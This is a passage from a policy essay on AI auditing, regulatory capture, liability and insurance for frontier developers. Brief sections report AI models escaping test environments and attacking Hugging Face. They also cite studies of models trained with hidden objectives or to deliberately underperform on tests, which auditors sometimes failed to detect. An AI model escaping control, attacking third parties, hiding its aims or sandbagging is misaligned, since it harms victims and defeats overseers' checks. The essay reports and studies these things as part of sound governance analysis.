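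Pooled fees are easier to arrange. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to the computing power they use, and an independent body could use the money to pay auditors. A levy funds the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms in a similar way. The pool could also buy computing power at list prices, so that investigators need not accept it from the company they are investigating. Donations serve a similar purpose now, but donors may not want to fund routine audits of every developer every year.

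Pooling developers' fees would do little by itself for METR or Transluce, which already refuse fees but depend on developers to invite them. The body that runs the pool would also have to choose the auditors and guarantee them access, and only a law can guarantee access when a developer refuses it. If developers controlled that body, the pool would only hide who was paying whom.

### Rotation

Replacing auditors regularly should stop them from growing too friendly with a client. The factory study supports this for individuals, since auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer problems. The evidence is weaker for replacing whole firms. New auditors need time to understand a company. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms, and Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of accounts was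 worse in the first three years after a change.

This learning period is a serious drawback in AI, where models and internal tools change within months. Rotating the people while keeping the organization seems better, at least until there are more organizations to choose from.

The current pilots at OpenAI have the opposite problem, since they last only weeks or months. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms. An evaluator that hopes for deeper access next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, even if its staff are honest. A single fixed term of perhaps three years, with no extension, would remove most of that pressure if neither side could end it early without a public explanation.

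### Checking the auditors' work

Backchecks may be easier in AI than in a factory in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test months later. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest monitors may get different readings. The law would have to require developers to keep the model copies and the records of every test.

Differences between an auditor's findings and a backcheck's are hard to interpret. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the auditor missed, the auditor may have been lazy, or the second team may simply have had a better idea. Backchecks should therefore start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, used the right version of the model and disclosed failures. An auditor's pay can be tied to those answers without penalizing honest scientific disagreement.

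The auditor also must not know which work will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through a former PCAOB employee the firm had hired. They used the lists to improve the paperwork before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. With six frontier developers, there would be too few audits for a checker to rely on keeping its choice of audits secret, so it would have to keep secret which tests it will repeat.

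### Making auditors liable

Victims or the government could sue careless auditors. That risk gives a paid auditor a reason to disappoint its client, and may explain why accountants in the going-concern study kept giving unwelcome warnings. But liability can also make auditors refuse the work or protect themselves by being too pessimistic.

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed credit rating agencies to the same liability as other experts when a bond's official documents quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, the market for some securities froze, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its own requirement to include the ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades.

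Most AI evaluators would also be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit might drive away the people who are best at the job. It makes more sense to hold evaluators liable for lying, hiding a test result or skipping agreed work, because a court can establish those facts without deciding whether the science was right. Losing a license or being banned from the profession may be a better penalty than damages.

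### Publishing the reports

Publishing audits lets outsiders catch weak ones and gives good auditors a reputation worth protecting. The value of publishing depends on what readers can see. For example, few investors could tell from a mortgage security's published AAA rating that the rating agency had ignored its own model.

Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues for publishing the evidence itself, because a young science cannot develop standards from opinions that nobody else can examine. Publication would also make an evaluator's honesty less important, since readers could check the reasoning themselves. Developers can reasonably object that some of this evidence would help terrorists or rivals.

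But findings withheld from the public can still be shared with others. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members oversee OpenAI and have no duty to enforce the law. It would be better if a public regulator also received the complete report at the same time as the developer. The regulator could then decide which removals were justified, and a second evaluator with the same access could check whether the published conclusions follow from the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to this now, without waiting for a law.

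## Whether public regulators can resist capture and keep up

Giving a public regulator every unredacted report helps only if its officials understand the reports and want to act on them, and critics doubt both. The classic argument about officials' motives comes from the economist George Stigler, who later proposed with Gary Becker that private enforcers should keep the fines they collect.

### How an industry captures its regulator

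Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation rather than have it forced on them, and that it mainly serves their interests. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed most directly with railroads, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks.

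Voters put up with such rules because each loses so little. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. Hardly any consumer lost enough to study the issue, but the oil companies gained enough to lobby hard. An industry offers politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for favorable rules, and a politician who refuses can expect it to support an opponent.

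Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He tried to explain the timing of state licensing for eleven occupations, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A critic in ProMarket thinks he overclaimed in his most famous line, that industries as a rule acquire their regulation. Stigler's article became the standard reference on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind between agencies.

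Later economists studied how capture happens. Dal Bó (2006) reviews models of several routes, including selective information, jobs for former officials, and threats. Regulators often have to learn about an industry from the companies in it. A company can exploit this without lying by handing over only the studies that support its position. It can also threaten to sue, to move jobs elsewhere, or to ask legislators to cut the agency's budget. These threats may work even on officials who want nothing from the industry.

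Companies may influence regulators more effectively with jobs than with bribes. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that everyone can see a company hiring former regulators, while bribes are secret. Current regulators learn that the company rewards those who treat it favorably, so nobody has to make an explicit deal, and ordinary anti-corruption rules don't help.

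Critics of the "revolving door" between regulators and industry long relied more on anecdotes than on data, according to Chicago Booth Review. The evidence now available is mixed. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that the prospect of a private job was generally associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skill.

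Capture also threatens private enforcement. An industry strong enough to capture an agency can also persuade a legislature to license weak verifiers or make verification voluntary. Stigler's theory is therefore a reason to be suspicious of any scheme that developers helped design, whether regulators or private monitors enforce it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues found that aviation is one of the industries in which public bodies are most involved in testing. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do most of the certification of American aircraft. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own planes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

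Two 737 MAX planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The plane's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not regain control.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame both Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attribute to regulatory capture. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives while Boeing paid and supervised them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the review of MCAS safety documents, which the FAA had at first kept for itself.

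The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, only 24 of them engineers, including six senior engineers. There was one engineer for about 60 of Boeing's representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives reported experiencing "undue pressure".

Communication was also poor. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual representatives, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The House committee found several cases in which representatives knew about a safety problem but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

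The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel thought the agency's engineers would probably have recognized the danger if they had known the details, so the FAA seems to have lacked information rather than skill.

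Delegation explains much of this failure, but Boeing's representatives worked for the company they were checking, and their careers depended on its managers. A licensed verifier with several clients would be more independent, so the case is stronger evidence against letting AI developers certify themselves than against hiring outside verifiers.

The FAA was itself responsible for other failures. The committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts to support Boeing's business interests, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made in roughly the period when the violations occurred. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that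 without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

The long-term record looks much better. By the FAA's count, US commercial aviation deaths per passenger fell by 95 percent over the two decades before the crashes. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The FAA cannot take all the credit, because manufacturers and airlines have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, which are public and kill customers. But the record shows that a regulator with serious weaknesses can oversee a very safe industry. Once the FAA did act, it kept every MAX in the country out of passenger service for 20 months, which no auditor or insurer could have ordered.

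### Powers on paper and people at desks

A single disaster cannot show whether public enforcement usually works. Economists have tried to find out by comparing countries' securities laws, which protect investors from fraud. For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares to the public. They used the answers to score how much companies had to disclose, how easily investors could sue, and how much power the public regulator had, then compared the scores with the development of each country's stock market. They concluded that private enforcement mattered more than public enforcement, and the World Bank took up that conclusion.

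Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that a regulator's legal powers are a poor measure of how much it enforces the law. They instead used its staff relative to the population and its budget relative to the economy, and got nearly the opposite result.

| | La Porta and colleagues | Jackson and Roe |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of public enforcement | The regulator's legal powers | The regulator's staff and budget |
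| Does public enforcement go with stronger markets? | Little evidence | Yes |
| Do easier lawsuits by investors? | Strong evidence | Mostly no |
| Do stricter disclosure rules? | Strong evidence | Often |

Jackson and Roe found that countries with better-funded regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed domestic companies and more new share offerings. Public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure rules, and more than rules that help investors sue. Some of these results weakened when they adjusted for a few influential countries, though public enforcement still mattered at least as much as private enforcement. They also found that two prominent measures of regulators' formal powers did not correlate with each other.

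The first result was not robust. An earlier draft of the paper, *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002), found that public enforcement did benefit markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. Later studies also contradicted the published version, according to *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

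None of this proves that hiring regulators makes markets grow. Rich countries with many shareholders can afford bigger agencies and have more voters who want them, and Jackson and Roe think the influence probably runs both ways. A large stock market is also a poor proxy for the absence of AI catastrophes. Still, the dispute is a reason not to judge the EU's AI Office by its legal powers, since it would score high on those but much lower on staffing.

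More inspections do not automatically produce more compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues worked again with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, this time to study its own inspectors instead of private auditors. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at these factories improved only slightly.

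The extra visits were random, and they often went to the wrong factories and found fewer extreme violations than the visits the regulator's staff chose. When the staff could choose, they inspected half of the factories less than once a year and visited some of the suspected worst polluters as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the staff's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The inspectors had poor information, and better monitoring would have helped them choose even more effectively.

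This supports Landes and Posner's view that a public agency's freedom to choose its cases is an advantage. But that freedom is also dangerous, as the Boeing case shows, because the FAA used it when it handed over the MCAS documents. An AI regulator could test a few randomly chosen safeguards at every developer each year and use the rest of its staff wherever it suspects trouble. Officials could then add checks but could not cancel the random ones as a favor to a developer.

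### Staff, budgets and pay

The EU's AI Office had about 35 people working on enforcement this summer to cover every general-purpose model on the European market. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing alone and still lost track of a critical piece of software. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FAA has to approve every new design and the AI Office does not have to approve models. But AI models change much faster than aircraft, and the extra staff the Commission has requested would not close the gap.

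Britain's AI Security Institute has been the best funded of the three main public bodies. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, which would pay for more than 300 specialists at the $250,000 each assumed earlier, though the money also has to cover research grants and computing. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, its first budget, which would pay for 40 such specialists if the institute spent nothing on computing.

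Governments cannot match what developers pay. The British institute advertised senior technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to the Wall Street Journal. Even so, the British institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will accept a large pay cut for work they consider important.

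Low pay may do more damage when those experts leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no evidence that the prospect of such a job influenced her work, and people with her experience have few other places to use it. But this is the situation De Chiara and Schwarz describe, in which officials can see that developers hire from the agency, even if no one promises them a job.

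A long ban on industry jobs would weaken that incentive and drive away many of the people an agency needs. Requiring officials to take a paid break of perhaps a year before joining a company they had recently investigated seems a better compromise. Private verifiers would need a similar rule, since their staff can move to OpenAI or Anthropic just as easily.

### How AI companies influence policy

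Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academics, and 9 control of information. The interviews help identify which kinds of influence to study, but they record what experts believe and do not measure how much any policy changed.

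The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has the opposite worry, that large developers will welcome strict rules. It applies a theory named after the bootleggers and Baptists who both supported bans on selling alcohol. In AI, sincere safety advocates provide the moral argument for regulation, and established companies support it because compliance costs hurt smaller rivals more. The complexity of AI helps the established companies, since legislators have to ask the industry how the technology works.

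So far the laws look more like the work of an industry that wants weak rules, as the experts fear, than of one that wants strict rules to use against its rivals. California and New York reduced the penalties in their bills and dropped compulsory audits before passing them. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out new competitors, but Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audit requirement, which if anything favors newcomers. R Street's theory could still prove right about a future licensing system, in which the cost of getting a license might keep small companies out.

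R Street would rely on private governance instead, because a provider that gave unreliable assurances would lose customers. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of this, but their ratings became less accurate as competition increased.

Developers have also begun to spend on elections, much as Stigler described. Leading the Future, a political group that wants to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Even without meeting a lobbyist, other legislators could see that they might be targeted too if they sponsored such a law.

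AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports it. Capture is harder when companies want different things, because each can tell officials what the others leave out. That protection would disappear on any issue where all the developers agree, and they probably agree that regulators should not delay their releases.

### Fryer's menu

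The Harvard economist Roland Fryer thinks regulators should stop trying to find out everything themselves. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), he argues that the hardest part of regulation is asymmetric information. A regulator cannot see a company's true costs, motives or daily behavior, and the company knows this and acts strategically. Rules that treat every company alike therefore produce paperwork without revealing which companies are dangerous.

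Fryer's main evidence comes from hiring. He works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal risk, although he says the algorithms selected on merit more than people did. He cites the AI Act's penalties of up to 7 percent of global revenue, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI. Providers of general-purpose models face at most 3 percent.

His solution is to offer companies a choice designed so that safe and risky ones choose differently. A company can get lighter rules by opening itself completely to a certified auditor, with a ruinous penalty for hiding a danger. Or it can keep its secrets but must pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call this screening. Similarly, insurers offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible, which appeals mostly to people who expect few claims.

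Suppose the audit costs $10 million, the penalty for hiding a serious danger is $1 billion, and the auditor finds a hidden danger 60 percent of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that companies on the open track do not pay for harm.

| Developer | Expected harm | Expected cost of the open track | Expected cost of the liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $30 million | $10 million | $30 million | Open |
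| Risky | $300 million | $10 million + 60% of $1 billion = $610 million | $300 million | Liability |

The regulator learns which developer is risky without inspecting either one, but only if the auditor is accurate enough. If the auditor found hidden dangers less than 29 percent of the time, the risky developer would choose the open track too. Gujarat's old auditors reported at most about one violator in eight, well below that threshold. If the auditor wrongly accused a safe developer more than 2 percent of the time, the safe developer would prefer the liability track.

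A deeper problem is that a catastrophe can do more damage than a company can pay for. Suppose the risky developer's $300 million of expected harm is a 0.3 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the company is worth $2 billion, it can expect to pay $6 million on the liability track. A safe company of the same size, with a 0.03 percent chance of the same disaster, can expect to pay $600,000. Both would rather pay that than $10 million for an audit, so neither chooses to be open. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

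Developers may also not know how risky they are. METR and Anthropic studied the same models and disagreed about whether they had crossed a warning threshold, so a developer could choose the wrong track in good faith. Even a menu that works perfectly lets the most dangerous developer avoid inspection by promising to pay later. That may be acceptable for hiring software, which thousands of companies use and no agency could inspect everywhere. There are about six frontier developers, so a regulator can inspect all of them and needs a menu much less.

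Fryer's idea is more useful for deciding how closely to inspect each developer. A regulator could require basic tests of all developers and offer fewer routine visits to those that give it continuous access to their records. If a developer turned down a good offer, the regulator would have a reason to inspect it more closely, though the developer might only be protecting trade secrets.

### Who can check the verifiers?

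Weil points out that it is circular to favor licensed verifiers on the grounds that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI. To keep verifiers honest, a public body must be able to second-guess their technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could build such a body, there would be much less reason to hand the work to verifiers.

Checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than conducting them all, which partly solves the staffing problem. The earlier estimate of 360 specialists was based on a separate team of twelve for each of five threats at each of six developers. A supervisor with one team for each threat would need 60 people and could recheck one developer's results at a time. That is more than the roughly 35 people who work on enforcement at the AI Office, but a government that wanted to could hire that many. The supervisor also wouldn't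 have to invent every test, since it could start by checking whether the verifier did what it reported.

This lets the supervisor employ fewer people, but not always less skilled ones. If a verifier reports that a model can help someone make a weapon, the supervisor can check by repeating the successful attempt. Reports that a model is safe matter most, but they are harder to check, because repeating the same tests would only repeat any mistakes the verifier made. To find a danger that the verifier missed, the supervisor needs a better idea or more persistence than a specialist firm.

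Another way to test verifiers is to give them models with known flaws, since planting a flaw is often easier than finding one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, failed. Later that year Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners made some models deliberately underperform on tests, and the team looking for those models could not reliably identify them.

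A supervisor could use planted flaws to compare verifiers. Suppose a careful verifier finds 80 percent of them and a careless one finds 30 percent. If the supervisor gives each verifier ten models with one planted flaw each and requires it to find at least six, the careless verifier has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and the careful one about a 3 percent chance of failing. The supervisor can do this without being better than the verifiers at finding flaws. But planted flaws may not resemble the ones that arise naturally, and a verifier that recognizes the test will try harder than usual.

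The FAA's experience is a reason to be cautious about relying on checks made after approval. In 2017 unions representing its engineers objected to a plan to move staff from reviewing designs early to auditing them after certification. They warned that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that many planes would already be carrying passengers by then. The inspector general had also found that the agency's oversight of manufacturers' representatives often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious dangers. An AI supervisor should therefore recheck the most dangerous capabilities before a model's release, and check record-keeping afterward.

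Weil's argument seems only partly right about expertise, because a supervisor needs fewer people than a full regulator and, for some checks, less skill. The argument is stronger on independence, because sampling audits does not protect a supervisor from capture if its officials want jobs at OpenAI or its budget depends on legislators whom developers help to elect. A small supervisor may be easier to capture, since a company has fewer people to win over. Requiring the supervisor to publish how many audits it rechecked and how many it overturned would help. Every engineer at a verifier should also have the right to contact the supervisor directly, which Boeing's representatives lacked.

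## Whether to enforce before harm or after it

A regulator with enough staff and independence still has to decide when to act. It can check a developer's precautions in advance and hold back a model that looks dangerous, or it can wait and make the developer pay for any harm. A fine for skipping a test falls in between, because it follows a violation but comes before any harm.

### Shavell's four considerations

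In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared safety regulation with liability, the duty to pay victims after harm occurs. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers usually do. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before the attack on Hugging Face (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). A developer that expects to pay for accidents can act on a warning like that long before anyone writes a rule. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as classified details about weapons,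 and they could collect incident reports from the whole industry. Nobody knows much about how likely a catastrophe is, so neither side has a clear advantage on the largest risks.

OpenAI or Google could compensate a company for a break-in, but not a country for a pandemic. The case for regulation is stronger when the developer couldn't pay for the harm, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it owns.

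Regulation also has an advantage when victims don't know whom to sue or lose too little to bother. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Someone who loses savings to a fraud written by a chatbot may never find out which chatbot wrote it, or that AI was involved at all. When losses are spread over millions of people, a lawsuit may not be worthwhile for any of them.

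Liability costs little to run until something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check even companies that would never have caused harm. This saving is a good reason to rely on lawsuits for the thousands of businesses that use chatbots, but it matters much less for the about six frontier developers. Spending the $75 million a year estimated earlier for 300 specialists would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by at least 0.075 percentage points.

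Most of these considerations favor acting before harm for catastrophes and waiting until after it for everyday mistakes. Shavell thought existing practice roughly followed this pattern, since ordinary accidents mainly lead to lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment also face regulation.

### Using both

Regulation and liability can also work together. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a regulator cannot tell which companies are most dangerous, so it must set one standard for all of them. Each company knows its own risk but may expect to pay for only part of the harm. It chooses the level of care x that minimizes

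x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The last term means that a company never pays more than it owns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six developers, five ordinary and one more dangerous. If an ordinary developer spends $x million a year on safety, the expected harm is $100/x million. For the dangerous one, it is $4,900/x million. The total cost of precautions and harm is lowest, at $240 million, when each ordinary developer spends $10 million and the dangerous one spends $70 million. The best single standard for all six is $30 million, which is too strict for the ordinary developers and too lax for the dangerous one.

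The table shows the total yearly cost, in millions of dollars, when developers expect to pay for 25 percent of the harm they cause and when they expect to pay for 1 percent.

| Method | Developers pay for 25% of harm | Developers pay for 1% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 300 | 1,212 |
| One standard for all | 360 | 360 |
| Both | 275 | 360 |

When developers pay for a quarter of the harm, using both regulation and liability is best. The regulator can lower the standard to $10 million, which suits the ordinary developers, because the threat of lawsuits leads the dangerous one to spend $35 million anyway. When developers pay for only 1 percent of the harm, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. Shavell proves that, in general, using both is best unless liability is so weak that only regulation affects what companies spend on safety, or companies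 bear the full harm and so need no standard.

Unlike the regulator in Shavell's model, one with six frontier AI developers to watch could learn which is the most dangerous and set it a stricter standard, so regulation could do better than the table suggests. But the model also assumes that everyone obeys the standard, whereas real enforcers have to make companies comply. In an extension of the model, companies may underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, and a standard can correct their mistake. A regulator with classified knowledge of biological weapons might be in this position.

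### A precaution that a developer would refuse

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year, so society should want the developer to take it. But if the developer has only $20 billion in assets, the precaution lowers its expected liability payments by only 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. The developer declines the precaution because taking it would lose $200 million a year.

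The same gap can lead a company to do things it should not do at all. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $500 million a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of the $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is twice the benefit, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million of it, so it releases the model. An official with the power to block the release could prevent this, if the law set a workable test. The Next Web reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and a 1 percent chance might not qualify.

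The result also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion in assets. Under a negligence rule, $30 billion would be enough, because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing after an accident and so would save 1 percent of its assets instead of 0.5 percent. This counts against Trout's preference for strict liability, but only if a court could recognize the right precaution.

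Insurance could help if insurers charged a lower premium to a developer that took the precaution. The premium would fall by 0.5 percent of the cover, so the saving alone would pay for the precaution only if the cover were at least $60 billion. If the developer's own $20 billion also remained at risk, $40 billion of cover would be enough. Both figures are well above the $20 billion that Trout thinks private insurers could offer one company.

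The developer would probably not buy that much cover voluntarily either. If it insured the whole $100 billion, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, a company indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, which is one reason to make insurance compulsory.

A rule that requires the precaution can deter the developer with a much smaller penalty. The developer saves $200 million a year by skipping the precaution, so a yearly fine of $600 million would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above one in three. The developer could also afford the fine, because no catastrophe would have wiped out its assets. This is probably the best economic argument for acting before harm.

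### Why insurance fails for the worst risks

A tail risk is a very unlikely event with extremely large losses. Suppose a model has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is less than Weil's figure for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, the same as before, and a precaution that halved the risk would again be worth $500 million. But a policy would have to cover $6 trillion for the premium saving to pay for a $300 million precaution, and $6 trillion is more than five times the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers. With a $60 billion policy, which was large enough in the earlier example, the precaution would cut the premium by only $3 million.

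Insurers also could not learn from experience whether a precaution had halved the danger, because if six developers each ran this risk, such a disaster would happen only once every 1,700 years on average.

A government backstop that costs the developer nothing would compensate victims without making the developer more careful. The most extreme disasters would also destroy the courts and insurers that are supposed to make the developer pay.

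### Damages for near misses

Weil, the law professor who favors compulsory insurance, has also proposed that courts act on such risks before a disaster. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. The extra sum would reflect the losses from such a catastrophe that the developer could not have paid.

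In the first example, the developer could pay $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, which leaves $80 billion unpaid. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, a court could charge $800 million for each one. At that rate, the developer would expect one near miss a year. A precaution that halved both risks would save it $400 million a year in punitive damages and $100 million a year in other liability. Together, these savings equal the $500 million a year the precaution is worth to society, so the developer would take it.

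The method can even cover tail risks. If a near miss happens once a year and a $10 trillion disaster once in 10,000 years, the charge is about $1 billion per near miss, which a large developer could pay. But a court would have to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. If the disaster were ten times as likely, the right charge would be $10 billion, and nobody has the data to choose between these figures.

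American law makes large punitive damages difficult to win. They usually require proof of malice or something close to it, not just carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The court has let judges consider harm that was likely to happen but didn't. But a catastrophe that follows only one in 100 near misses would hardly count as likely, so Weil's proposal would probably need a new statute.

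The proposal could also encourage secrecy, because a company that faces an $800 million charge for each near miss has a strong reason to hide the ones that outsiders have not noticed. A law could reduce the charge for companies that report promptly and increase it for those that conceal an incident. Even then, the method would not prevent a disaster that gives no warning, or one that requires different precautions from the small accidents before it.

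### Which company should bear the duty

Many AI products involve two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a business such as a travel agency adapts it for its own customers. Liability or a safety standard can apply to either company, and two recent models of regulation suggest that which company it applies to can matter as much as whether enforcement comes before or after harm.

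*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate fees with the provider, add their own safety training, and compete for customers. In the baseline case, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest, because it can charge more for a safer AI model. But it may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm and it collects only part of the gain.

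In Tsoy's model, making the provider share the firms' existing liability raises the provider's fee but leaves safety and profits the same. Suppose a travel agency pays a $30 fee and expects $10 in accident costs for every 1,000 conversations. If a law moves $4 of those costs to the provider, the provider raises its fee to $34. The agency still pays $40 in total, and preventing an accident still saves the two companies the same combined amount.

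Making the two companies liable for harm that neither paid for before can raise or lower safety. In the model, safety investment rises and falls with the accident cost that more training could prevent, multiplied by the gap between the highest price a customer would pay and the costs that training cannot reduce. Suppose the preventable cost is 2 cents per sale and the gap is 50 cents, so the result is 100. If new liability adds 1 cent of preventable cost and 5 cents of unpreventable cost, the result rises to 3 × 45 = 135, and companies invest more in safety. If it adds only 0.1 cents of preventable cost and 10 cents of unpreventable cost, the result falls to 2.1 × 40 = 84, and companies invest less because each sale has become less profitable.

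Standards work more reliably in this model. Requiring a minimum level of safety from the provider or the firms never lowers total investment, though a very strict minimum can drive companies out of the market. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, similar firms, and a technology that does not let one firm drive out the others, and he excludes catastrophic risks. His result about fees therefore applies to a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, but has little bearing on an attack on a third party. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI, so the company had no customer to pass the cost to.

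In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer and a specialist firm that take turns improving a product's safety and share the revenue, which grows as the product becomes safer. They find that a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer spends less on safety when it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

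The table shows a simple version in which the two companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
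| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

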